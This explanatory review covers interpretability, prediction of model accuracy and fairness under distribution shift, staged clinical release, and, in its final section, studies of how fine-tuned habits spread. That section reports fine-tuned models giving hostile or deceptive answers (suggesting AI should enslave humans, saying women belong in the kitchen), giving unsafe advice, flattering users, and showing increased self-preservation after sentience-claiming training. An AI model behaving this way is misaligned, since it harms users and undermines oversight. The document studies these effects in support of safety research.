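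In the fine-tuned model, concepts accounted for 89% of the total size of the contributions to the scores. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. Removing the remainder ε would have raised the figure to 100%, but the researchers kept ε because the model performed much worse without it. The equation also covers only the later part of the computation, so it shows how much "engineering" contributed to the word "he", but not how the earlier layers computed that the concept was present.

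A named concept may also include information that its name doesn't indicate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that includes gender. An auditor who relied on the label would miss the bias, even though the calculation of the concept's effect would be exact.

The concepts also did not always give reliable control. In a late version from the main training run, about a third of the tested concepts never became active when the researchers tried to steer towards them. The researchers link this problem to rarer concepts. Steering scored 1.02 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combined the presence of the concept with the quality of the text, while a plain written instruction scored 1.16. Further training raised the steering score to 1.15.

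### The dispute over explanations after training

Madsen and colleagues base their case against post-hoc analysis on two conditions. An explanation should correctly predict what happens when someone changes the input or the activations, and the change should be of a kind that occurred in training. Ordinary training aims only at good predictions, so it doesn't ensure either condition. For example, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and a blacked-out image region may be unlike anything in the training data.

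Underspecification is another objection to explaining networks after training. Two networks with the same accuracy can work differently inside, and even correct explanations of them may contradict each other. The explanation depends on which network a training run happened to produce. Fixing the list of concepts in advance gives every trained model the same concepts, although the models may still use them differently.

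This second objection matters more to a scientist who wants to know what a kind of data teaches networks in general than to an auditor who has to judge the one network that a hospital or employer will use. The first objection is stronger, but an auditor can often test the condition by changing the activations and comparing the result with the prediction. Passing this test on many varied cases is good evidence that the condition holds, though it doesn't guarantee that it holds for every input.

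Researchers who develop post-hoc methods also defend them on practical grounds. Vitry and colleagues point out that an auditor may have only a finished model, with no access to the training and no labels for the bias. They present their method as a first step that requires few resources, before a developer decides whether to retrain. Delzer and Bender's comparison also supports post-hoc methods, because repairs guided by explanations did better than the standard alternatives when examples were scarce.

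Models with built-in explanations still need some of the same tests. To find out whether a "sports" concept also encodes gender, an auditor would have to compare the concept's activity on matched texts about men and women, or train a probe on it, and then check whether the gender information affects the output.

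## Predicting accuracy where deployment differs from training

A repaired model can pass all its developer's tests and still fail at a hospital that supplied none of the data. The hospital wants to know the model's error rate there before anyone relies on it. Mathematical upper bounds on that rate are guaranteed to hold but are usually too loose to help, so researchers have looked for measurements that predict accuracy in practice.

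### What mathematics guarantees

Let P be the training distribution, Q the deployment distribution, and ℓ a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model's average losses on the two, R_P and R_Q, are then its error rates, and

R_Q ≤ R_P + D, where D = ½ Σ |p(x, y) − q(x, y)|

The sum covers every combination of input x and label y. D is the total variation distance, which also determines how well a classifier can tell two datasets apart. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The bound holds because R_Q − R_P = Σ (q − p)ℓ. This difference is largest, and equals D, when the model is wrong on every case that is more common in deployment and right on all the others.

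Suppose a detector meets three kinds of X-ray, and only their proportions change.

| Kind of X-ray | Share in training | Share in deployment | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 60% | 2% |
| Blurred | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Shows an implanted device | 5% | 25% | 30% |

D is ½(0.20 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20. The error rate rises from 4.6% to 10.2%, which is below the bound of 24.6%. If a model were wrong on every X-ray with a device and on no others, its error rate would rise from 5% to 25%, exactly its own bound.

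Nobody knows Q in advance, and for images D is often close to 1. Because a network could tell two hospital systems' X-rays apart almost perfectly, D between them must be at least 0.999, so the bound permits an error rate of 100%. A new scanner could also bring D close to 1 by slightly changing every image, even if every diagnosis stayed the same. The bound also adds the same D for every model, so it can't show which model the change will affect least.

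Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains a more refined bound, which Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010:

R_Q ≤ R_P + ½d + λ

Here d counts only the differences between P and Q that the chosen type of classifier can detect, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that type achieves on both distributions. An auditor can estimate d from unlabelled deployment data, but needs labels to estimate λ. Restricting d in this way helps little for a large network, because a network that can tell the two hospitals apart pushes ½d close to 1 again.

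An auditor can make better predictions by knowing what kind of change to expect. Suppose a detector finds 90% of ill patients and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones. If the share of ill patients rises from 10% to 30%, the error rate rises from 5.5% to 6.5%, provided that ill patients look the same as before and healthy ones do too. This kind of change is called label shift. Zhao warns that naming a type of shift does not make its assumptions true.

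No method can guarantee accuracy on kinds of input that the training data never covered. Zhao proves this by comparing two worlds that agree on all the training data and have opposite labels everywhere else. Suppose a developer trains a detector only on adults, and 20% of the patients in deployment are children. Any answer about a child is wrong in one of the two worlds, so the error rates on children in the two worlds add up to 20% of all patients. The detector is therefore wrong about at least 10% of all patients in at least one world, and no one can tell from the training data which world is real.

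### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even with good coverage, training may not determine how a model behaves in deployment. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied underspecification, in which many models do equally well on the usual test. They distinguish this from the case in which a shortcut is the best predictor in the training data, where every model trained the same way should fail in the same way. Under underspecification, one model may fail in deployment while another trained the same way succeeds.

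To detect underspecification, the researchers trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and then ran stress tests, which target behaviour that the usual test does not measure. In the medical case, they fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. AUC varied more across the networks on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images in the standard test, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). They also compared the predicted probabilities of two of the networks with how often patients had the disease. The two networks' results were nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different on the new one.

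In the language experiment, the researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the usual test. The stress test used sentences that mention one person by profession and another person, with wording that makes clear which of them the pronoun refers to. For each profession, the researchers measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the model's answer, then correlated this with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Earlier work had found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, across entirely different types of model.

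Accuracy on the usual test was almost unrelated to this gender correlation (rank correlation 0.08), so choosing the most accurate of the 100 models would not have reliably selected one that relied less on stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to its architecture or training method. A hospital that receives a retrained model should therefore repeat the stress tests, even if the training data and the usual test score are unchanged.

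### How well predictors rank models

Researchers usually judge a predictor by how well it ranks models by their accuracy after the shift. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) compared predictors on 44 chest X-ray models and four outside X-ray collections. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026; "OOD" means out-of-distribution) did the same with 48 models on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. The table gives average rank correlations.

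| Predictor | Data needed from deployment | X-rays | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on the old type of data | None | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Agreement between models | Unlabelled inputs | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| STAMP | None | 0.72 | Not tested |
| Circuit alignment | None | Not tested | 0.88 |

A good ranking helps a buyer choose between models, but it does not give their error rates. If every model lost 30 percentage points of accuracy at the new hospital, their order would stay the same, and the best of them might still be unsafe. Ranking also doesn't help an auditor who has only one model to judge.

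### Accuracy on the old test set

The simplest predictor needs only labelled data of the kind the developer already has. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and tested them on both familiar and shifted data. The two accuracies usually lay close to a line

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

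The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, turning 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 95% into 1.64. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a model with 90% accuracy on the old data would have 78% on the new data, and one with 95% would have 87%.

The line often fit closely, explaining 99.6% of the variation in accuracy between models on a re-collected version of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, however, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so an auditor can't assume that a line fitted to one family of models applies to another.

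If the line holds and slopes upwards, an auditor can rank models without any data from deployment. Predicting their actual accuracy does require such data, because the auditor needs a and b, and the direct way to find them is to test several models on labelled deployment cases.

The trend did not hold in a medical test that closely resembles the auditor's problem. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from another. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained after averaging each model's results over ten training runs, so chance differences between runs can't fully explain it. Strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, reduced the spread.

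Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later showed, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, that this relationship sometimes reverses, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on shifted data. In those cases, a developer who selects models by their accuracy on familiar data will miss the ones that do best on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can cause this reversal. Plausibly, the network uses the irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels, and relying on those features then causes errors on new data.

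*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) gives an extreme example from a widely used collection of fake news. It measures performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier raises false alarms or misses cases. A small language model had an F1 of 0.9999 on validation data and 0.26 on articles about topics absent from its training data. The model had learned traces of where the articles came from. Five seeds gave nearly the same result, so identically trained models shared this failure, and training more copies would not have helped.

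The classifier still ranked the new articles fairly well, with an AUC of 0.95. Most of the drop in performance came from the cut-off for calling an article fake, which no longer suited the scores. The best possible cut-off would have raised F1 to 0.80, but finding it requires labelled articles on the new topics. A simple linear model ranked the new articles better than the language model did.

D'Amour and colleagues found another limit when they compared 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in seed. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones, and accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on the pixelated ones. This is compatible with the linear trend, because Miller and colleagues compared models with widely different accuracies. The old test set can separate good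 models from poor ones, but it is less useful to buyers, who usually have to choose between a few good models.

### Agreement between models

Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, so measuring it requires no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when models' accuracies on old and new data lie on a line, the agreement between pairs of models lies on a line with the same slope and intercept. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes the procedure, which is to collect unlabelled deployment inputs, run several models on the old and new data, fit a line to the agreement of the pairs, and use its slope and intercept to estimate each model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data.

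Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of the old inputs and 78% of the new ones, and another pair agrees on 95% and 87%. These figures give roughly a = 1 and b = −0.5. A model with 92% accuracy on the old test set should then be about 82% accurate in deployment.

A simpler version uses the agreement rate itself as the estimate of accuracy. In theory, this requires the models' average confidence to match their accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that the estimates still had rank correlations with actual accuracy of 0.93 on artistic versions of ImageNet objects and 0.98 on the RxRx1 dataset, even though confidence did not match accuracy on either.

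A measure can rank accuracies well and still estimate them badly. D'Amour and colleagues tested copies of an image classifier on pictures of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Two copies agreed on 49% of the images, but each was right on only 26%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. Using agreement as an estimate of accuracy would have given nearly double the true figure.

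Shared mistakes are a particular problem when checking for inherited bias, because models that all learned the same hospital marker from the same data can agree at a new hospital and all be wrong. The fitted line is vulnerable too, because it relies on the trend that failed on the tissue slides. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison, the line method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points on PACS, and the method ranked models poorly on the X-rays.

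### Consistency on pairs of X-rays

STAMP starts from the idea that a reliable model should give similar answers to two X-rays of the same patient, even if the position or exposure differs. A chest X-ray model outputs a list of probabilities, one for each diagnosis. Let SV be the average squared distance between the lists for two X-rays of one patient, and AV the same average for two different patients. The score is

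STAMP = 1 − SV/AV

with a tiny constant added to AV to prevent division by zero. If SV is 0.02 and AV is 0.10, the score is 0.8. Mahbub and Biswas used 2,000 pairs of each kind from the NIH collection, all from the original source of data, and the calculation took about 12 seconds per model.

The score's rank correlation with performance was between 0.84 and 0.86 on three of the outside collections, one from Vietnam and two from the United States. On the fourth, which tested only for pneumonia, the correlation was 0.31, because the score covered all 14 diagnoses. Using only the pneumonia output raised the correlation to 0.66.

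The models' ordinary AUC on labelled NIH images ranked them slightly better on average than STAMP did, 0.727 against 0.715. Mahbub and Biswas leave this test out of the comparison in which they present STAMP as the best predictor that uses only the original data. STAMP still adds some information, since its correlation with performance was 0.54 after adjusting for the NIH result and the number of parameters. It is most useful when the original labels are missing or unreliable.

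A model could also score well by relying on a consistent shortcut, such as the patient's sex, because it would treat both X-rays of one patient alike. Mahbub and Biswas report other failures. One network looked stable on NIH patients but was not equally reliable in Vietnam, and two others gave such confident answers that the scores could not separate them properly. They also expect the method to perform worse when the relationship between image and diagnosis changes.

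For ordinary photographs, they paired images of the same class, which requires class labels. They ranked 27 models on five kinds of shift, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98.

### Similarity of circuits

The circuit method compares what happens inside the network. For each class, such as "dog", Banerjee and colleagues extract the circuit that the network uses on photographs and the one it uses on paintings. A similarity S_ij between 0 and 1 compares the circuit for class i in one style with the circuit for class j in the other. With c classes, the circuit alignment score is

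CAS = (1/c) Σ_i S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} S_ij

The first term is high if the network recognises a dog in the same way in both styles, and the second is high if it uses similar circuits for different classes. If the similarity between styles is 0.8 for the dog circuits and 0.7 for the horse circuits, and the similarities across classes are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is the difference between the two averages, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

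On PACS, the score ranked models better than accuracy on the original data did (0.88 against 0.73). The advantage was similar on two larger collections (0.82 against 0.68 and 0.79 against 0.62). The method needs images from several sources, although the paper describes it as prediction from a model's weights alone. With one source, the correlation was only about 0.39 to 0.52, so a developer whose data all come from one hospital would gain little. Extracting the circuits also requires some extra training.

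The choice of models may have made accuracy easier to predict. A quarter of the 48 models had ordinary training, and the rest used special methods meant to help with new conditions. The ordinary ones clustered at low scores and low accuracy, so a predictor could do well partly by recognising the training method. Their low accuracy is odd, because *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best special methods across seven datasets. A harder test would compare equally well-tuned models.

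Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of sources grows. The proof assumes that models with higher accuracy after the shift have higher average circuit scores, but this is the claim a buyer would most want proved. They checked the assumption on their own models, all image classifiers, and recommend using the score alongside ordinary validation.

### Whether fairness carries over

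A model that treats groups equally at one hospital may not do so at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), using six collections of chest X-rays from around the world, along with images of skin and eyes. They found that disease classifiers used demographic shortcuts, and correcting for these could close the gaps between groups on data like the training data. But the models that were fairest on such data were often not the fairest at new sites. Models whose activations carried less information about patients' demographics tended to do better at new sites, so probing for this information is a useful extra check when a buyer compares models.

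A model can be fair at one hospital and unfair at another even if it ignores group membership completely. Suppose it makes more errors on images from portable scanners than on images from fixed ones. Groups A and B then have the same error rate at a hospital that uses only fixed scanners. At a second hospital, where more of group B's patients are too ill to move and need portable scans, group B has a higher error rate. Correcting for demographic shortcuts at the first hospital could not have prevented this, because the model used none.

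The random seed may matter too. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a skin condition classifier with different random seeds. In an analysis they call exploratory, accuracy on one of the darker skin types appeared to vary more between versions than chance would explain (p = 0.03). Two versions with the same overall accuracy could therefore differ in how fair their results are to patients.

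A model with high predicted accuracy can still be less accurate for some groups than for others. Mahbub and Biswas also tested STAMP on photographs of household objects from homes with different incomes. Models with higher scores were more accurate overall, but they also tended to have a larger gap in accuracy between high-income and low-income homes (rank correlation 0.75). A buyer who used the score alone would probably have picked a model with one of the larger gaps. The only direct way to check for such gaps is to test the model on labelled cases from every group at the new site.

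### Staged release

A few hundred labelled deployment cases can be enough to measure accuracy instead of predicting it. If a model is wrong on 10% of 400 randomly chosen cases from the new hospital, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. That is smaller than the agreement method's average error on PACS, and the measurement doesn't depend on a linear trend. Releasing the model in stages can provide these cases while limiting the harm from its mistakes.

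Utah began a pilot of this kind in October 2026 (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). An AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, doctors review the decisions after the prescriptions are issued. After that, they check a weekly sample.

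As with the 300 error-free test cases earlier, a review of n cases without an error gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If doctors find no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's error rate is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. A single error among the 500 would raise the 0.6% bound to about 0.9%. These bounds assume that the doctors notice every error. If they noticed only half, 500 cases with no reported errors would show only that the true rate is below about 1.2%. Doctors may miss a reaction that appears weeks later, or accept a reasonable-looking suggestion that they would not have made themselves.

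The bounds apply only to patients like those already seen. If 2% of the first 500 patients have very dark skin, the review covers only ten of them, and even if it finds no errors in those ten cases, the upper bound on the error rate for that group is 26%. Early patients may also differ from later ones, for example by being younger or more comfortable with technology. A developer should therefore return to full review when offering the service to a new group. Full review is also needed after an update, because further training can change a language model's behavior on tasks that the training didn't cover.

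A weekly sample can reveal a later decline, but a small one may take weeks to do so. If the error rate settles at 1% and doctors check 20 cases a week, they have an 18% chance of seeing an error in a given week and will wait five or six weeks on average for the first. With 100 cases a week, the chance is 63%. Doctors could also check extra cases from groups that were rare in the first 500, as long as they report these separately from the random sample.

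## Predicting how a language model's trained habits spread

A company that fine-tunes a language model to write code can measure how often the code works. That figure does not show how the model will answer someone who asks for medical advice or for its views on women, and many such questions have no single correct answer to score. The company needs to know which of the model's dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations, the training has changed. Examples include flattering users and giving reckless advice. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes accuracy scores as snapshots of behaviour that show only surface competence.

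In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model remained as accurate as before on a standard test of truthfulness. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful, deceptive or hostile to people, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip.

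### Insecure code and hostile answers

The best-known case of a habit spreading was reported by Betley and colleagues in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for ordinary help and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning it. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original model rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a standard set of eight questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. In one answer, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. The 20% figure applies only to those eight questions, not to the model's conversations in general.

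Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. Since the second dataset contained the same flawed code, Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on whether the assistant's behaviour implies bad intentions.

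The second control later proved less clean. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiments and also asked the standard questions in a form that resembled the training data. For the models trained on secure code or on the teaching dataset, they presented each question as material for a class. For the models also trained on helpful chat, they asked for the answer as Python text.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, questions resembling the training data |
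|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |

When asked about gender roles as part of a class, one model trained on the teaching dataset replied that women belong in the kitchen, though nothing in its fine-tuning data concerned women. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect with this dataset (0.3%), so the result also depends on the model. An auditor who knows what a model was fine-tuned on should write some test questions in the style of that data, because all five of these models would have passed on the standard questions alone, though four misbehaved on questions in that style.

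Other kinds of training data have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts on other subjects after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports data chosen to produce this effect.

### Competing explanations

A language model fine-tuned on bad answers in one subject can start giving misaligned answers in others. OpenAI researchers attribute this to characters that the model learned to imitate from its pre-training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers can lower the loss by making a malicious character more active, and that character then influences answers on other subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest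 influence on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them.

This is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but it doesn't explain why training favours a general change over a narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn to give bad advice on just one subject, but only with a penalty added to the loss. Without the penalty, general misalignment achieved a lower loss and was more robust to disturbance. Image classifiers similarly settled on colour rather than shape when both fitted the data.

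Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil character. For each of several fine-tuned models, they extracted the direction in activation space that separated misaligned from aligned answers. The directions from the models trained on medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from the medical and insecure-code models were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. A single direction therefore cannot account for every case. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since they found ten influential features that different training data activated in different combinations.

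Li and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with models that were simply told to be evil. The fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts that resembled their training data. The instructed models showed no such pattern on average, but they differed widely, and in one of the four models tested, the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning.

Some of the effect may come from more superficial changes. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer rating questions while playing various characters. The share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, but also to 48% after training on secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in one model and at first found that about 40 examples of good advice removed it. The good advice was much longer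 than the bad advice, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared once they made the lengths similar.

### Raising 24 traits one at a time

Emergent misalignment shows the side effects of only one habit. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic study of 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation, caring about the user and willingness to help with harmful requests. They strengthened each trait in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on 50 answers that displayed the trait. They also tried instructions, examples in the prompt, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for showing the trait.

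A language model then graded the altered models on every trait, using at least 100 test questions for each. The side effect on trait B of raising trait A is

S(A → B) = z_B(after raising A) − z_B(before)

where z_B is the average grade for trait B, converted to log-odds and divided by its standard deviation. Side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the change in the intended trait.

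The researchers then compared ways of predicting the side effects of fine-tuning. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the measured results.

| Basis of the prediction | What it requires | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | Training and testing other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | Testing the model, no training | 0.58 |
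| Average side effect of raising the other traits | Many earlier training runs on the same model | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecast | Descriptions of the traits and tests | About 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | A few training runs | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | Psychological research | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast about itself | Questions to the model | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of B on A | Training on B | 0.18 |

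The method in the third row ignores which trait the training was meant to raise, yet it predicts side effects as well as instructing the model to show that trait does. Many side effects are therefore part of a general drift that almost any fine-tuning causes, which is a reason for caution about the other rows. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift pointed strongly towards the base model, as if new training partly undid the developer's earlier work. If the three models drift in similar ways, part of the 0.71 may also reflect drift.

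Some of the trait-specific effects were unwelcome. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on average, although research on human personality would suggest the opposite. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations.

The study is small. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so they could not separate a trait's usual side effects from chance variation in a single run. They left out 10 of the 72 fine-tuning runs meant to raise a trait because the trait hardly changed. These included the attempts to make Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron more caring towards users, so there is less evidence about training that reinforces good behaviour. The training answers also displayed traits other than the intended one, so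 some apparent side effects may already have been present in the data.

### What a rank correlation of 0.35 is worth

Suppose a company asks Claude Opus 5.5 which side effects a planned fine-tuning will have. If the forecasts and the true effects both follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.35 between them means the forecast orders two randomly chosen side effects correctly about 62% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the predictions from other models, which have a correlation of 0.71, would be right about 76% of the time.

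The company will care most about the largest increases in harmful traits. If it tests only the 10% of side effects with the highest forecasts, it will find about a quarter of the actual top 10%, compared with a tenth if it chose at random. With a correlation of 0.71, it would find about half.

Even these figures may overstate the accuracy a company could expect. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35 depending on which of several theories the researchers gave Claude to reason from, and a company could not have known in advance whether it was using one of the better prompts. A ranking also doesn't show whether the largest side effect is big enough to matter. A company could reasonably use the forecast to decide which traits to test first, but not to skip any tests, especially as the full set for all 24 traits has only 3,683 questions. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests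 after any fine-tuning.

### Forecasts from the data and the model's internals

Other researchers look for warning signs in the model itself. In 2025, Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors. To obtain one for "evil", they instructed a model to be evil, then to be kind, and subtracted the average activations:

v = average h (evil instruction) − average h (kind instruction)

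If fine-tuning moves a model's activations along v, the model has probably become more evil. The researchers also proposed using such vectors to screen data before training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these directions form early in pre-training and can still steer the finished model, so a measurement on a base model may remain useful after fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues tested their toxic persona feature as an early warning of misalignment. They trained the model on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples, and the feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect. Tests of the model's answers showed no misalignment until that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The warning therefore comes before the bad behaviour appears in tests, but only after the model has been trained.

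Li and colleagues used the base model to predict where misalignment would appear. They measured the distance between a prompt's activations and the average activations of the training prompts, as 1 minus the cosine similarity. The fine-tuned model tended to give worse answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates how well the method would predict the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers first averaged groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances. They also selected the layer with the best correlation for each model after seeing the results, although many other layers showed the same trend.

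Distance did not predict the effect of adding a few random tokens to the end of a question. These tokens hardly change the question's meaning, but they made the average harmfulness score of the answers vary by 52 to 74 points out of 100. A fitted direction predicted this effect better, but fitting it required scores from the fine-tuned model.

A different approach is to predict how strongly a habit will spread from how strongly the model has learned it. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users on one subject, then tested them on others. The rate of the habit on the trained subject and its rate on another subject followed a straight line, as Miller and colleagues found for accuracy, on the same stretched scale. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1, for example, a model that gives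 unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 16% of the time. If the medical rate were 84%, the home repair rate would be 31%.

The researchers fitted the line to all but one model, then tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each model. In the median case, the line explained 94% of the variation in flattery and 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. There were exceptions, such as when the training data concerned extreme sports and the test concerned medical advice. In that case, the slope was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

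Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so the habit spread less only if the model also learned it less well. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of subjects, so it may help developers contain a habit. It made no clear difference for flattery.

An AI system can also read the training data and forecast its effects. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a forecaster receives a description of the model, the dataset and a possible failure, such as deception, and estimates the probability that training will make that failure more common. Its forecasts were well above chance and better than those of a simple forecaster that knew how weaker models had behaved after the same training, but they were not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports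 that neither leading language models nor human annotators could effectively spot the signals behind subliminal learning by reading the data.

Steering a model's activations instead of retraining it can also have side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours in three models and found that the side effects were largely predictable from the unsteered model. Steering doesn't change the parameters, so this finding may not apply to training.

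### Regularities and surprises

Few of these results were predictions made before anyone knew the outcome. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, and experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it. Researchers proposed the toxic persona and the preference for general solutions as explanations afterwards. Li and colleagues' distances and Mukherjee and colleagues' lines use information that would be available in advance or from other models, but the researchers tested them on training runs they had already completed. The clearest forecasts came from AI systems that were given datasets or descriptions but not the results. These forecasts were better than chance but often wrong.

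An optimist can argue that habits spread in regular ways that researchers are only beginning to measure. Models from different companies often react alike to the same training, and one line can fit results from models of different sizes and designs. On this view, the experts' forecasts failed in 2025 because nobody had yet collected the data, and forecasts should improve as researchers measure more cases.

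A pessimist can point out that researchers find these regularities only after someone thinks to test for a particular habit. Nobody could have known how habits carry over between medical and home repair advice without first training models on one and testing them on the other. The teaching dataset seemed harmless until researchers changed the wording of the questions, and training for cooperation had a side effect that nobody would have predicted from psychology.

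When a developer fine-tunes a new model on data that earlier models were trained on, the side effects in those models are a fairly good guide to what will happen. Predictions are probably unreliable for a new kind of data or an untested habit. The models in these experiments may also be unusually easy to predict, because most were trained on a single narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that such training may be a poor stand-in for the broad fine-tuning of commercial models.

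Social bias is still closer to the second situation. None of Hunter and colleagues' 24 traits measures prejudice, so their results cannot show which kinds of training make a model more sexist or racist. The remark about women and the kitchen was discovered because one of the eight standard questions happened to be about gender roles.
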